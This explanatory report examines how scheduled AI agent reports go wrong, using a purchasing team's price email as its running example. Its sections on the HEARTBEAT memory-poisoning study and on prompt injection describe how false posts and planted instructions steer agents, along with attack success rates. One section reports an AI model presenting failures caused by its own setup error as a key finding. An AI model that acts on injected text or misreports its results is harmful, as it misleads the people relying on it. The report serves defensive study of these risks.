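Here *r* is a result's rank, *b* is 1 if the result descends from the old claim and 0 otherwise, and *s* is its similarity in meaning to that claim, from 0 to 1. If the top three of five results are exact copies of the old claim, ED is 2.13 / 2.95, or 0.72. In the experiment, ED was about 0.4 without the extra notes and 0.93 with them. The correction lowered it only to about 0.7, and it was still about 0.66 after 30 more lookups.

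The purchasing team's agent would save six notes in six working days. In the experiment, looking up the wrong claim repeatedly did no harm, but saving it again each time did. The researchers put the claim in memory themselves, so the experiment does not show how often wrong claims get there.

### The HEARTBEAT study

An agent can also remember claims that nobody asked it to collect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, 2026) studied this in OpenClaw, open-source software for personal assistants that keep a memory and work in the background. OpenClaw's "heartbeat" woke the agent at regular intervals to check sources such as email, messages and news feeds. The tasks were listed in HEARTBEAT.md, the same reserved filename that silenced Wu's assistant for 13 hours.

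The heartbeat ran in the same session as the user's own conversation, so an agent that found an urgent email could raise it in the chat and already knew what the user was working on. But the model handled each heartbeat like another message from the user, and what it read during a heartbeat entered the same history. The user saw little of this because the chat window hid the background steps, and the software suppressed the agent's reply when it had nothing to report.

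The researchers describe a path from exposure to memory to behavior. While running in the background, the agent reads a false claim. The claim stays in the session's history, and the agent may also write it to a long-term file such as MEMORY.md. Later the agent relies on it to answer the user, who never saw the original.

To test each step, the researchers built a closed copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Five agents with different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, read posts with false information in nine scenarios. There were three scenarios each about software versions with known security flaws, invented financial products with a hidden weakness, and nonexistent scientific papers. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged whether each answer relied on the false claim, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

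In the first test, the agents were asked the question immediately, in the same session. The agent with the "Bold" personality had the highest rate, 61.1 percent, when the post appeared to come from a moderator and every comment agreed with it. Under the same conditions, all five agents averaged 47 percent, and the "Skeptical" agent's rate was 16.7 percent. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the author's status. Access to web search did not change Bold's overall rate, partly because the agents did not always use it.

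In the second test, each agent read the false post and did some unrelated tasks. The researchers then asked it to save its notes, varying the strength of the request, and asked the question in a new session. The third test was the same, except that the false post was one of 20 in a feed the agent browsed. New ordinary posts also kept arriving, and OpenClaw could trim old material from the history. The table gives the results without web search.

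| Request to save | One post: saved | One post: later answer misled | One in 20: saved | One in 20: later answer misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Save everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Review the whole session and save useful findings | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

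The study's headline figures of 91 percent for saving and 76 percent for later influence are therefore maxima, reached only with the strongest request and a single post. With web search, the later-influence figure fell from 75.6 to 42.2 percent, and the mixed-feed figure fell from 17.8 to 11.1 percent. Each cell has only 45 runs (five agents in nine scenarios), so small differences mean little. For example, the drop from 17.8 to 13.3 percent in the fourth column is a difference of two runs.

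The zeros in the top row show that the agents did not choose the bad options without the false claim, and that nothing carried over into a new session unless the agent had saved it. A person might ask an agent to save notes only now and then, but a stored instruction that ends with "save anything useful for tomorrow" repeats the request in every run.

The purchasing team's agent reads five chosen websites, so it should encounter fewer false claims than an agent on a social network. But when it does encounter one, it gives the page its full attention, as the tested model did with the single post. The tests used only one small model, which Anthropic has since replaced, and a stronger model might be more careful.

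### What has changed in OpenClaw

All these measurements come from the January 24, 2026 version. A fix proposed on February 16 removed heartbeat runs from the session's history if they had found nothing to report. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that the broader risk remained, because the agent still handled background material and the user's requests in the same context.

According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, ordinary scheduled jobs have since replaced the heartbeat. Setup still creates one such job, "Proactive check", which users can edit or delete. It normally runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation. This job therefore still uses the shared conversation by default, but the January percentages may not apply to the current software or to newer models.

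### How a claim loses its source

An agent can read a claim in somebody's post and weeks later treat it as fact. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens when the agent writes a note to memory. If a user mentions living in Seattle, an agent might save "The user lives in Seattle". It might save the same sentence after reading the claim in a third party's message, and the note would not show which source it came from.

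The researchers built 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, once from the user and once from a source the user had not endorsed. The researchers tested seven models with seven ways of writing notes. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some notes gave an unendorsed claim more authority than its source allowed. On average, the models left out 74.0 percent of the unendorsed claims, kept 8.2 percent with their limits intact and gave 17.8 percent too much authority. About two-thirds of the unendorsed claims that got into the notes therefore lost their limits.

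The loss affected what agents did next. Given a note without its source, seven models carried out an action about as often when it was forbidden (50.3 percent of cases) as when it was allowed (49.4 percent). Mentioning the source in the note's wording lowered the rate of forbidden actions only to 40.5 percent. A separate label stating what the note could be used for lowered it to 5.8 percent, or to 2.7 percent when the wording also mentioned the source, without reducing the allowed actions.

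For the purchasing team, the claim might come from a distributor's blog post predicting that aluminum prices will rise 8 percent in January. A note that reads "aluminum up 8 percent in January" states the forecast as fact, and the January report may repeat it without a link. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' evidence, recommends storing a note's source type, time, supporting evidence and history of changes. Without these, a later check can examine only the note's text.

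### Pages that contain instructions

A *prompt injection* is text in outside material, such as a web page or email, that an agent treats as an instruction although the user did not write it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing, with an AI deceived instead of a person. The false posts in the HEARTBEAT study were different because they contained no instructions for the agents.

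The harm an injection can do depends on the agent's access. Willison warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. If the purchasing team's agent can only read public pages, an injection may spoil the report. If it can also read the team's confidential contracts, prices from them may end up in the report. With an unrestricted email tool, the agent could send those prices to a stranger before anyone looked at the report.

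Models have become better at ignoring such instructions. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, in which the success rate was 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also warns that attackers who adapt to a defense have succeeded more than 80 percent of the time in published tests. OpenAI calls resistance to these attacks a "hard, open problem".

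The companies' advice is therefore mostly about limiting access. OpenAI recommends giving an agent only the data it needs, setting it specific tasks, and checking the details before confirming an email. When a report goes out unread, nobody makes that last check. Anthropic considers tools that act riskier than tools that read, and recommends human oversight when the stakes are high. It also advises users to allow internet access only to sites they trust. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Anthropic suggests starting with read-only tasks. OpenAI's sample schedule for daily meeting briefs likewise tells the agent to return them without sending messages or changing events.

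### What the remedies cost

Starting each run in a fresh session keeps old conversations out of the report. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* recommends this for reports, but a job created in a chat normally reads the recent part of that chat, so the user has to choose the isolated setting. A fresh session also costs less, because the model does not have to process the old history each time.

An agent that starts each run in a fresh session loses context from earlier runs. If someone told it last week to use prices without tax, it won't have that rule unless the team adds it to the stored instruction. It also won't have yesterday's figures. Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron*, a guide to another agent, suggests having an ordinary script download a page and compare it with the previous version, so the model only has to interpret the difference. This restores the comparison, but if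 the script's file contains a wrong price, the new price will be compared against it.

Dated notes with sources address that problem. For each price, the team could store the unit, tax status, collection time and web address, and have the agent calculate changes from these records rather than the text of old reports. A program could then block comparisons between Monday's taxed price and Tuesday's untaxed one. When Zhan and colleagues required models to save a claim, adding an instruction to preserve its source and the user's endorsement reduced upgraded claims from 55.8 to 9.9 percent, while almost no notes were lost.

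However, stricter limits on which notes a model uses can remove useful information. Li, Yao and colleagues tested a system that admits only one note per original source, withholds notes that a correction has replaced, and prioritizes verified facts. It raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 82.5 to 92.0 percent across the histories with and without extra notes. Without the verified facts, the same filtering left accuracy at 63.7 percent, because the model had lost the old answer and had no new one. When corrections were missing or unreliable, the full system lowered accuracy from 37.8 to 21.2 percent. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that more detailed checks before saving notes could also reject valid ones, and still blocked unsupported ones inconsistently.

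Giving agents separate permissions limits the damage from an injection. OpenClaw suggests that one agent with few or no tools read untrusted material and pass a summary to the main agent. A fresh session is no substitute, because it clears the conversation but not the agent's permissions. The purchasing team could go further and restrict the reading agent to returning ten prices with their units, dates and sources. An ordinary program would then put them in a table and email it to a fixed list of addresses.

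That arrangement gives up much of what the team wanted from an agent. The program can't explain a price change or mention a strike at a supplier's plant unless the reader is also allowed to pass on free text, which could contain a false claim or an instruction. Requiring approval for each email preserves the written summary, but OpenAI pauses the task until the user has reviewed it, so the 7 a.m. report may still be waiting at nine. A price that includes tax can also pass from the reader to the sender without breaking any permission, as long as it has a valid number, date and source.

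## Two automated feeds that spread errors: United Airlines in 2008 and England's coronavirus counts in 2020

The harm done by a wrong price in an emailed report depends on what the purchasing team does with it. The experiments with AI agents measured how often reports go wrong, but not how much harm the errors do. Two accidents from before AI agents give some idea, because economists later estimated what would have happened if the accidents hadn't occurred. In 2008, investors dumped shares in United Airlines after an old article about its bankruptcy resurfaced as news. In 2020, a size limit on data files kept 15,841 positive coronavirus tests in England from contact tracers.

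### How an article from 2002 became news

United's parent company filed for bankruptcy in December 2002, and the *Chicago Tribune* published an article about it on December 10. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) uses press reports to reconstruct how the article resurfaced almost six years later.

On Sunday, September 7, 2008, a 2002 article about United Airlines' bankruptcy apparently appeared in a list of the most viewed business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper. The article had no date that tied it to 2002. A Google News program found the page and added it to the index, which made it searchable. On Monday morning, an employee of a financial information company found the article while looking for recent bankruptcies. The employee sent Bloomberg Professional, a market news and data service for investors, a summary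 with a link to the article.

Software therefore took the article from a newspaper's archive to the search results. Google's program indexed it, and the newspaper's site probably compiled its list of popular stories automatically. But a person chose the article, summarized it and passed it to investors. It is unclear how much of the selling that followed came from people and how much from trading programs.

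According to Techdirt's *United Airlines Shares Plummet 75% On Misinformation; Blame Game Begins* (2008), the company was Income Securities Advisors, and the employee had searched Google for "united bankruptcy 2008". Adding a year to a search does not limit the results to that year. The companies disagreed about what the employee could have seen. Schaper reported for NPR that the research firm insisted the story carried the date September 8, 2008, while a Tribune spokesman said its content was clearly about 2002. Both could be right if, for instance, software had added a current date to an undated page.

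The text did contain a clue, since it gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at about 12 dollars on the morning of September 8.

### Seven minutes of selling

The table follows the share price that Monday, in New York time. On the previous Friday it had closed at 12.30 dollars.

| Time | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 a.m. | The employee sends the summary to Bloomberg's service | $11.85 |
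| 11:00 a.m. | The price reaches its lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:03 a.m. | A headline citing the article appears on Bloomberg News | Not given |
| 11:07 a.m. | The NASDAQ exchange halts trading in the shares | About $8 |
| 11:16 a.m. | Bloomberg publishes United's denial | Trading halted |
| 11:29 a.m. | Bloomberg publishes a correction | Trading halted |
| 12:30 p.m. | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
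| 4:00 p.m. | The market closes | $10.92 |

United's share price had lost 76 percent of Friday's value before the Bloomberg News headline appeared, so the employee's summary was apparently enough to start the fall. The price had recovered more than half of the loss before United's denial, so some investors must have recognized the mistake, or at least bet that there was one, without waiting for a correction.

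At the lowest point, United's market value was down by about 1.2 billion dollars. American, Continental, Delta and US Airways, which the article was not about, also fell by between 25.6 and 31.8 percent at their worst that morning. The five airlines' combined loss reached about 3.5 billion dollars. They had recovered most of it by the close, but were still worth over 500 million dollars less than on Friday.

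### A week to recover from a false report

United's shares ended the day 11.2 percent below Friday's close, although everyone could know by then that the report was false. Some of that loss might have happened anyway, because the whole market moves from day to day. To separate the two, Carvalho and colleagues estimated how United's shares normally moved with three other prices:

*r* = *c* + β₁*m* + β₂*a* + β₃*o* + *e*

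Here *r* is the return on United's shares over 15 minutes, *m* the return on the US stock market, *a* the return on an index of airline shares and *o* the return on crude oil, all minus a risk-free interest rate. The constant *c* and the three β values come from data for March 3 to September 5, 2008, and *e* is the part of United's return that the rest of the equation doesn't account for. The researchers then started from Friday's close and used the actual market, airline and oil returns from September 8 onward to calculate the path that United's share price would probably have taken without the false report.

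For the rest of that week, the actual price was on average 19 percent away from the estimated path, and at times 25 percent. It fell as low as $9.12 on Thursday. The gap did not close until September 16, the seventh trading day, when it averaged 1.6 percent.

This estimate assumes that nothing else specific to United moved the shares that week. The formula explains only about 40 percent of their usual variation, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers was about to collapse. But the result hardly changed when Carvalho and colleagues added the share prices of financial companies to the formula. They also found little evidence that the shares had become harder to trade or that investors had lost confidence in information about United. A later summary, *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2011), left the cause open.

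The other four airlines also took about a week to return to their estimated paths, so the slow recovery was not limited to one company. Share prices were also slow to return to normal after two earlier hoaxes. In 1999, a fake takeover report raised PairGain Technologies' shares by more than 30 percent. In 2000, a fake press release lowered Emulex's shares by more than 58 percent. Both frauds reportedly came to light before the market closed, yet PairGain ended the day up 10.3 percent and Emulex down 6.5 percent.

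### How England lost 15,841 cases

In 2020, commercial laboratories analyzed coronavirus tests from the public and sent the results as plain text files to Public Health England, then the country's public health agency. BBC News' *Excel* reports that an automatic process then copied the results into Excel templates and uploaded them to a central system. That system supplied the public dashboards and NHS Test and Trace, the service that asked patients who they had met and told those contacts to isolate.

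The agency's developers had chosen XLS, a file format from 1987 that holds at most 65,536 rows. Each test result used several rows, so a template could hold only about 1,400 cases. Any further cases were left out of the upload. The format that replaced XLS in 2007 holds 16 times as many rows.

In his statement to Parliament on October 5, *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*, the health secretary was less specific and blamed a failure in the automated transfer of files from the laboratories. Accounts differ on whether the software dropped the extra rows or failed to upload whole files that were too large. Either way, the cases did not reach the central system.

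Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) reports that 15,841 cases were missing from the daily figures between September 25 and October 2, including 11,968 from the last three days. A fixed limit would produce this pattern as infections rise, because every positive test beyond the limit is lost.

Readers had little reason to suspect the published figures, which were believable for a growing epidemic. In the week before the discovery, England's daily total ranged from 3,277 to 5,599, according to Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?* Agency staff found the problem late on Friday, October 2.

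The government had decided in July to replace the system and had awarded the contracts in August, but data were still passing through the old one. As a temporary fix, the agency split the results into smaller batches so that no template would reach its limit.

### Late tracing

All the patients had received their results on time, with advice to isolate, but the people they might have infected had not heard from contact tracers. Clark (2020), who chaired the House of Commons science committee, cited the government's scientific advisers as saying that a total delay of more than 48 to 72 hours before contacts isolate significantly affects the spread of the virus.

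Public Health England had transferred all the missing cases to the tracing service by 1 a.m. on October 3, but the tracers still had to reach the patients. In Parliament two days later, the opposition's health spokesman, Ashworth (2020, *Covid-19 Update*), put the number of untraced contacts at up to 48,000, or about three per case. The health secretary replied that tracers had reached 51 percent of the patients by 9 a.m. that day.

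Weeks later, on October 26, Harding (2020), the head of NHS Test and Trace, reported that tracers had reached 79 percent of the patients and notified 76 percent of the contacts those patients named. If the other patients had as many contacts, only about 60 percent of all the contacts were notified (0.79 × 0.76). Just over half of the named contacts had actively confirmed the notification, but most of those who had not lived with the patient and probably knew already.

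A human decision may have added to the delay. *Witness Statement of Haroona Irshad-Franklin* (Irshad-Franklin, 2025), evidence to the public inquiry into the pandemic, describes 18,000 records that a technology problem held up at about this time. Irshad-Franklin, who then led the tracing operation, says a clinical team decided to release them late and that this damaged the service. This is apparently the same incident, despite the different number, but the account is hard to reconcile with the agency's statement that it transferred the cases immediately.

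### Estimating the extra infections and deaths

The lost cases were spread unevenly across England. Fetzer and Graeber used this as a natural experiment, in which some places are exposed to a problem more than others roughly by chance. They compared 315 local districts from early July to the end of October 2020.

They worked out how many late cases each district had from two dates in the official data, the day of the test and the day the case first appeared in the published figures. Old versions of the dataset showed which cases had appeared later than usual. The researchers then checked whether infections rose faster after the error in districts with more late cases.

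Some of the analyses compared only districts whose epidemics had developed very similarly before the error, because places with more infections naturally have more late cases too, and comparing a badly hit town with a lightly hit one would be misleading. Suppose two towns had the same number of infections and the same growth until late September, and then one had 60 late cases and the other had 10. If infections afterward grew faster in the town with 60, the difference would be attributed to late tracing.

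The 2020 version of the study links the error to between 126,836 and 185,188 extra infections and between 1,521 and 2,049 extra deaths. That is 8 to 12 extra infections per late case and roughly one extra death for every 8 to 10 late cases. The final version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2021), reports the effect as percentage reductions. Compared with the cases that the system initially missed, proper tracing was associated with 63 percent fewer subsequent infections and 66 percent fewer deaths over six weeks.

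Fetzer and Graeber's findings depend on the assumption that the number of late cases in a district was unrelated to how its epidemic would have developed anyway. They found no relation between the number of late cases and a district's population or its earlier levels and trends of infection, and their results held when they controlled for more than 50 local characteristics. *Does contact tracing work*, a review of the study's 2020 version from the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, says they looked carefully for influences that could undermine this assumption but notes that unmeasured ones could remain.

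The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. People travel between districts, so a late case in one town can cause infections in another, and epidemics do not grow in proportion to their causes. Fetzer and Graeber warn against taking the totals at face value. Tracing also got worse in the districts with the most late cases, so some of the extra infections may have come from an overloaded service becoming slower with new patients too.

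*Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a 2025 review, rates as high quality the one natural experiment it found on a tracing failure, apparently this one. It still calls the evidence on contact tracing inconclusive because the other 12 studies were all models. It also lists the experiment's result as not suggesting a benefit, although Fetzer and Graeber concluded the opposite.

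### Why one error lasted minutes and the other days

Bloomberg published United's denial 23 minutes after the employee sent the summary. The error in England's coronavirus counts lasted eight days. The speed of correction depended heavily on who could see the mistake.

The false bankruptcy report was public, and United knew that it had not filed for bankruptcy and had every reason to say so at once. In England, nobody was in a position to recognise the error so easily. Patients had their results but could not know that their names were missing from a file. Contact tracers had never heard of the missing people, so they could not notice their absence, and readers of the dashboard saw a total with no sign of a gap.

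An emailed report can have the disadvantages of both cases. If the purchasing team's agent falsely reports that a supplier has gone bankrupt, the error is like the one about United, but the supplier can't deny it because it isn't on the mailing list. The error may last until someone on the team phones the supplier.

The two errors also did harm in different ways. Investors acted on false information, while the tracing service's staff did not act when they should have because they received nothing about the missing patients. Similarly, the purchasing team might place a hasty order because of a false price rise, or place no order because its report left out a price cut. The team would find the hasty order in its accounts, but it might never learn of the missed bargain.

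### What a correction can't undo

A correction does not reverse what people did before it appeared. An investor who sold 1,000 United shares at the lowest price received $3,000. When trading resumed an hour and a half later, buying them back would have cost about $11,250. Unless the exchange cancels such a sale, the seller bears the loss.

The same is true of an infection, which can also cause others. In a hypothetical case where one late referral leads to one extra infection, and each infected person infects 1.3 others five days later, the chain includes about nine people after 20 days (1 + 1.3 + 1.69 + 2.20 + 2.86). If the tracers call the original contact on day 20, they are too late to prevent the other eight infections.

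The correction in England also distorted the data. The authorities added the missing cases to the UK totals for Saturday, October 3 and Sunday, October 4, bringing them to 12,872 and 22,961, BBC News' *Covid* reported. In England alone, Sunday's published total was almost four times the highest daily total of the previous week. A program that compared each day with the day before would have reported a sharp rise in infections, although many of the people counted had tested positive days earlier.

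The purchasing team's report would have the same problem if the agent put a late correction into today's price. It would be better for the agent to correct the old entry under its original date, recalculate the price changes that used it and tell readers which earlier emails were wrong. The correction should go to everyone who received the original email, though anyone who got a forwarded copy may still not hear about the mistake.

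### What an AI agent might have noticed

An agent in the employee's place could have read the whole article in seconds, compared the 97-cent share price with the current one, and looked for a statement from United or reports in other newspapers. A current language model could probably date the bankruptcy to 2002 without searching.

None of this would have been certain. Copilot, for example, missed the age of the BBC's 2006 article about a vaccine trial. An agent that took the date from a search result without looking for one in the text would have made the same mistake as the employee. It might also have sent the summary sooner, since it would not have needed time to read and type.

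In England, an agent with access to the laboratories' original files could have compared the number of cases before and after the transfer, or noticed that full templates kept ending at the same row. But it would have needed an instruction or some other reason to look, and in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, agents that received partial data seldom went back to check. If the agent had written the transfer program itself, it could have chosen the same file format.

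An agent that only read the central system each morning would have had less chance of catching the error. Its report would have left out the missing cases even if it had correctly copied the day's total and calculated the change since the previous day, and had linked to the official dashboard.

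## Automatic checks before a report is sent

*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that analyze data, treats checking as a separate stage of the work because silent errors raise no alarm. A program can compare dates, counts and numbers before an email goes out, but it can't easily tell whether the agent has understood the request. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that leaves understanding to the language model and uses ordinary software to check what it can verify.

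### Checking each step of an analysis

RADAR sits between an agent and its files. The agent decides what the question means, which tables to use and how to combine them. For each step, it must submit an instruction that names the operation and its inputs. RADAR keeps a record of what each table contains and how much of it the agent has inspected. If an instruction conflicts with that record, RADAR blocks it and returns the reason, and the agent chooses a correction.

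In one of the test tasks, the agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. An agent without RADAR merged the two tables without specifying which rows belonged together, so the software paired every row of one with every row of the other. This produced 25 rows instead of five, with no error message. On the same task, RADAR blocked the merge because both tables had several rows and the instruction had no matching rule, a check that doesn't depend on what the rankings are about. The agent then matched the entries by rank.

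RADAR blocks a step only when it has enough evidence against it. Suppose a query asks for rows where the country is "United States". If the agent has listed every value in that column and found only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR blocks the query. If the agent has seen only the first few rows, RADAR lets the query run, because "United States" might appear further down. When a query returns nothing, RADAR provides a diagnosis but doesn't block the step, since an empty result can be correct.

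Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, an earlier agent that repeatedly checks its own plans, on 1,054 tasks. Both used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. RADAR made silent errors on 289 tasks, compared with 405 for DS-STAR, and gave no answer on 24, compared with 84. RADAR's silent errors still affected 27 percent of the tasks, and this count includes only runs that scored zero, so it leaves out partly wrong answers.

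Most of the improvement came from fewer mistakes in combining or reshaping data, which fell from 12.4 to 3.7 percent among the tasks that got an answer. Mistakes in choosing the data fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 percent and remained the most common kind. RADAR's rules can detect a merge with no matching rule, but they can't detect that a team wanted prices without tax.

Yan and colleagues also tested RADAR with parts switched off. Silent errors rose from 289 to 377 without the checks and feedback, and to 409 without the part that shows the agent relevant content from its sources before it starts. Showing the agent this content therefore helped at least as much as checking its work.

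### Right answers from wrong calculations

A correct answer can also hide an error. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks which region had the highest average revenue per active customer, excluding trial accounts. An agent might include the trial accounts, or group customers by sales office instead of region, and still name the right region by luck.

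The purchasing team could have this problem if it wants the average price of the grades its steel supplier has in stock, but the agent's query leaves out the stock condition. While all 40 grades are in stock, the query returns the correct average of 700 dollars, so a trial run would not reveal the error. If the 20 expensive grades sell out, the correct average falls to 600 dollars, but the report still shows 700.

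Dutta and Moharir measured how often correct answers have faulty calculations behind them by having Claude Haiku 4.5 write database queries for 100 questions. The model wrote each query in three ways: directly, after a short summary of the planned steps, and after a structured plan. It got 20 answers right with the direct method, 22 with the summary and 24 with the structured plan. A program then compared the queries behind those correct answers with reference versions, and 11 (55.0 percent), 13 (59.1 percent) and 11 (45.8 percent) failed the comparison.

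There were too few correct answers to show which of the three methods is best. The 95 percent confidence interval for direct queries runs from 31.5 to 76.9 percent. The program rejected some queries that it could not prove equivalent to the reference, so the share of answers that were right by luck is probably lower than these figures. But the experiment shows that a check on the final number alone can pass a calculation that will fail when the data change.

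Dutta and Moharir recommend an *execution contract*, a record of the tables, filters, grouping and formula that the agent intends to use. A program can compare it with the query before the query runs. But if the agent misreads the request, the contract and the query may contain the same mistake. The request for a scheduled report is the same every day, so the purchasing team could write the contract once, instead of the agent, and specify prices per tonne, before tax, for grades in stock.

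### Seven checks for the price report

The team could also have a program apply the seven checks in the table to every morning's prices. The simple rules for bad pages would run first and remove most of the block pages and empty shells.

| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Date on the source | Last month's release on an unofficial mirror | An old price on a page that always displays today's date |
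| Number of rows | A list with 20 of the supplier's 40 steel grades | A list of 40 grades with last week's prices |
| Unit | A price per pound among prices per tonne | A price with tax, which is also in dollars per tonne |
| Plausible range | The 503 from an error message, stored as a price | Yesterday's price reported as today's |
| Change since yesterday | A taxed price on the first day | The same taxed price on the second day |
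| Independent source | A misprint on one website | An error that both websites copied from the same release |
| Saved copy of the page | A price that appears nowhere on the page | A real price from the wrong line of the page |

The date check has to use the price's own date, not the download time. The row check compares the number of rows in the list with an expected count, such as yesterday's, so it will raise a false alarm when the supplier drops a grade from the list.

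There may be no independent source to check a price against. A published market price can confirm a metal's approximate price, but only the supplier knows what it charges, so a recent invoice may be the best comparison. A saved copy of the web page lets a program search for each reported price and lets a person see later what the page contained. The search won't catch the error if the agent copied the wrong price from the page.

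Range checks are popular because they are easy to write, but they can't catch a wrong value that falls within the normal range. Suppose one material has cost between 380 and 440 dollars over the past year, and the team accepts anything from 360 to 460. The check stops the taxed price of 495. One morning the true price is 412.50, but the agent gets an old copy of the page and reports yesterday's 405. The range check passes it, as would any range that accepts normal prices. Other checks would pass it too, because the unit and the number of rows are right, the reported price hasn't changed since yesterday, and the saved copy of the page contains 405. Only checking the date or comparing the price with an independent source could reveal the error.

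Later, a strike pushes the true price to a record 498 dollars. The range check then blocks a correct figure on a morning when the team badly needs it. The team could raise the upper limit to 500, but any range that accepts 498 also accepts the taxed price of 495.

The check on daily changes should compare each price with the last one that passed, or a blocked price of 495 will become the next day's baseline. But after a real jump, the check would block the new price every day until someone confirmed it.

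Every added check also brings false alarms. The program that Lerman and colleagues tested on web scripts flagged 3 percent of good batches. If the purchasing team's checks together flagged 3 percent of good prices, and the false alarms were independent, at least one of ten good prices would fail on 26 percent of mornings (1 − 0.97¹⁰), or about 68 mornings a year. The team can adjust the limits to reduce this number and test each check on altered copies of a supplier's page to confirm that it still raises an alarm when it should.

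### AI models as reviewers

A second language model could read the finished email and look for errors that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a summary that calls a fall in price a rise. The main problem is that AI reviewers tend to be too generous. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports on a test by the Center for AI Safety in which people normally judge whether AI agents' freelance work is as good as a professional's. When AI models did the judging, GPT-5.5's score came out almost three times too high and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times too high.

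The AI judges did rank the models correctly. A reviewer like this might help the team choose between two versions of its instruction, but it would be unreliable for deciding whether a particular report is good enough to send.

The Center for AI Safety explains that a judge has to open the files in professional software and inspect them, which current agents do badly. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but the 3D model was flawed, and a judge had to open the model to find out. A price report is much easier to inspect, but the email alone is still not enough. A reviewer that sees only the email can confirm that a rise from 405 to 412.50 is 1.9 percent, but it needs the saved page to find out whether 412.50 includes tax.

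Even the strongest models fall short on real office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. A model that reviews its own report may repeat its mistakes, so a different model is probably the safer reviewer.

An error in an earlier round of the tests is closer to the purchasing team's problem. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their limit on text length too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. The model then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. If a price report presented a failed download as a shortage, a reviewer could catch the error with the download records but would have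 little reason to doubt the email alone.

### Running the same task more than once

A program can also compare several runs of the same task and flag any differences in the answers. This catches only errors that vary between runs, and recent measurements suggest that many don't.

The *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has 80 questions that an agent must answer from spreadsheets and documents. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives one example, which asks how much California's Medicaid program spent on medical transport. Artificial Analysis runs every question five times and counts it as solved only if all five answers are correct. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, with 50 of the 80 questions solved (62.5 percent).

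A different model, Inkling 2 Small, had the highest score for a single attempt, at 71.3 percent, so GPT-6.2 Astra got at least 28.7 percent of single attempts wrong. All of those errors were on the 30 questions that it did not solve every time, and it must have been wrong in at least three-quarters of its attempts at them. Running those questions again would usually produce another wrong answer.

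*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern on database tasks. Each model attempted every task three times under identical conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right every time on 65 tasks, wrong every time on 28 and inconsistent on only 7. Two other models, DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o, were consistently right or consistently wrong on 78 to 79 percent of tasks. If the purchasing team's agent behaved like Sonnet, comparing three runs would be certain to show a disagreement on only 7 of the 35 tasks with an error. It might show more, because the three wrong answers on each of the other 28 tasks could differ.

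Older models varied more on some tasks. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) asked OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 the same data science questions 100 times each. GPT-4o succeeded and failed about equally often on medium-difficulty charts and hard prediction tasks, so a second run would have been much more informative there.

Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy. In Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, a ranking of agents on general assistant tasks, the most consistent agent was right only 34.7 percent of the time, while an agent that was right 74.7 percent of the time ranked sixth for consistency.

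*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), which tested one data analysis task, recommends many runs and models from at least two providers. The cheapest way for the purchasing team to apply this would be to have two different models extract the prices from the saved pages and compare the results. This could reveal that one model had picked the taxed price. But if the saved page is a day old, both models will extract yesterday's price and the comparison won't catch the error.

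### What to do when a check fails

Dutta and Moharir suggest using failed checks to decide whether to show an answer, block it or refer it to a person. When a price report fails a check, the three main choices are to withhold the whole report, send it with the doubtful figure marked as missing, or ask someone before sending it.

The same checks can lead to very different losses of data and staff time, depending on what happens after a price is flagged. With false alarms on 3 percent of good prices, the program would wrongly flag about 78 of the 2,600 prices in a year. If it withheld the whole report whenever it flagged a price, the team would lose 68 reports and the 680 prices in them, nearly all of them good. If it marked only the flagged prices as missing, the team would lose 78 prices. If a person checked each flagged price instead, at ten minutes each, the work would take 13 hours a year.

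Withholding a report makes sense when the fault affects all of it, for example when all five pages have last week's dates or the file with yesterday's prices is missing. The team should still get a short message explaining why. Otherwise people may assume the email is late, or use the previous day's report without realizing that the new one failed.

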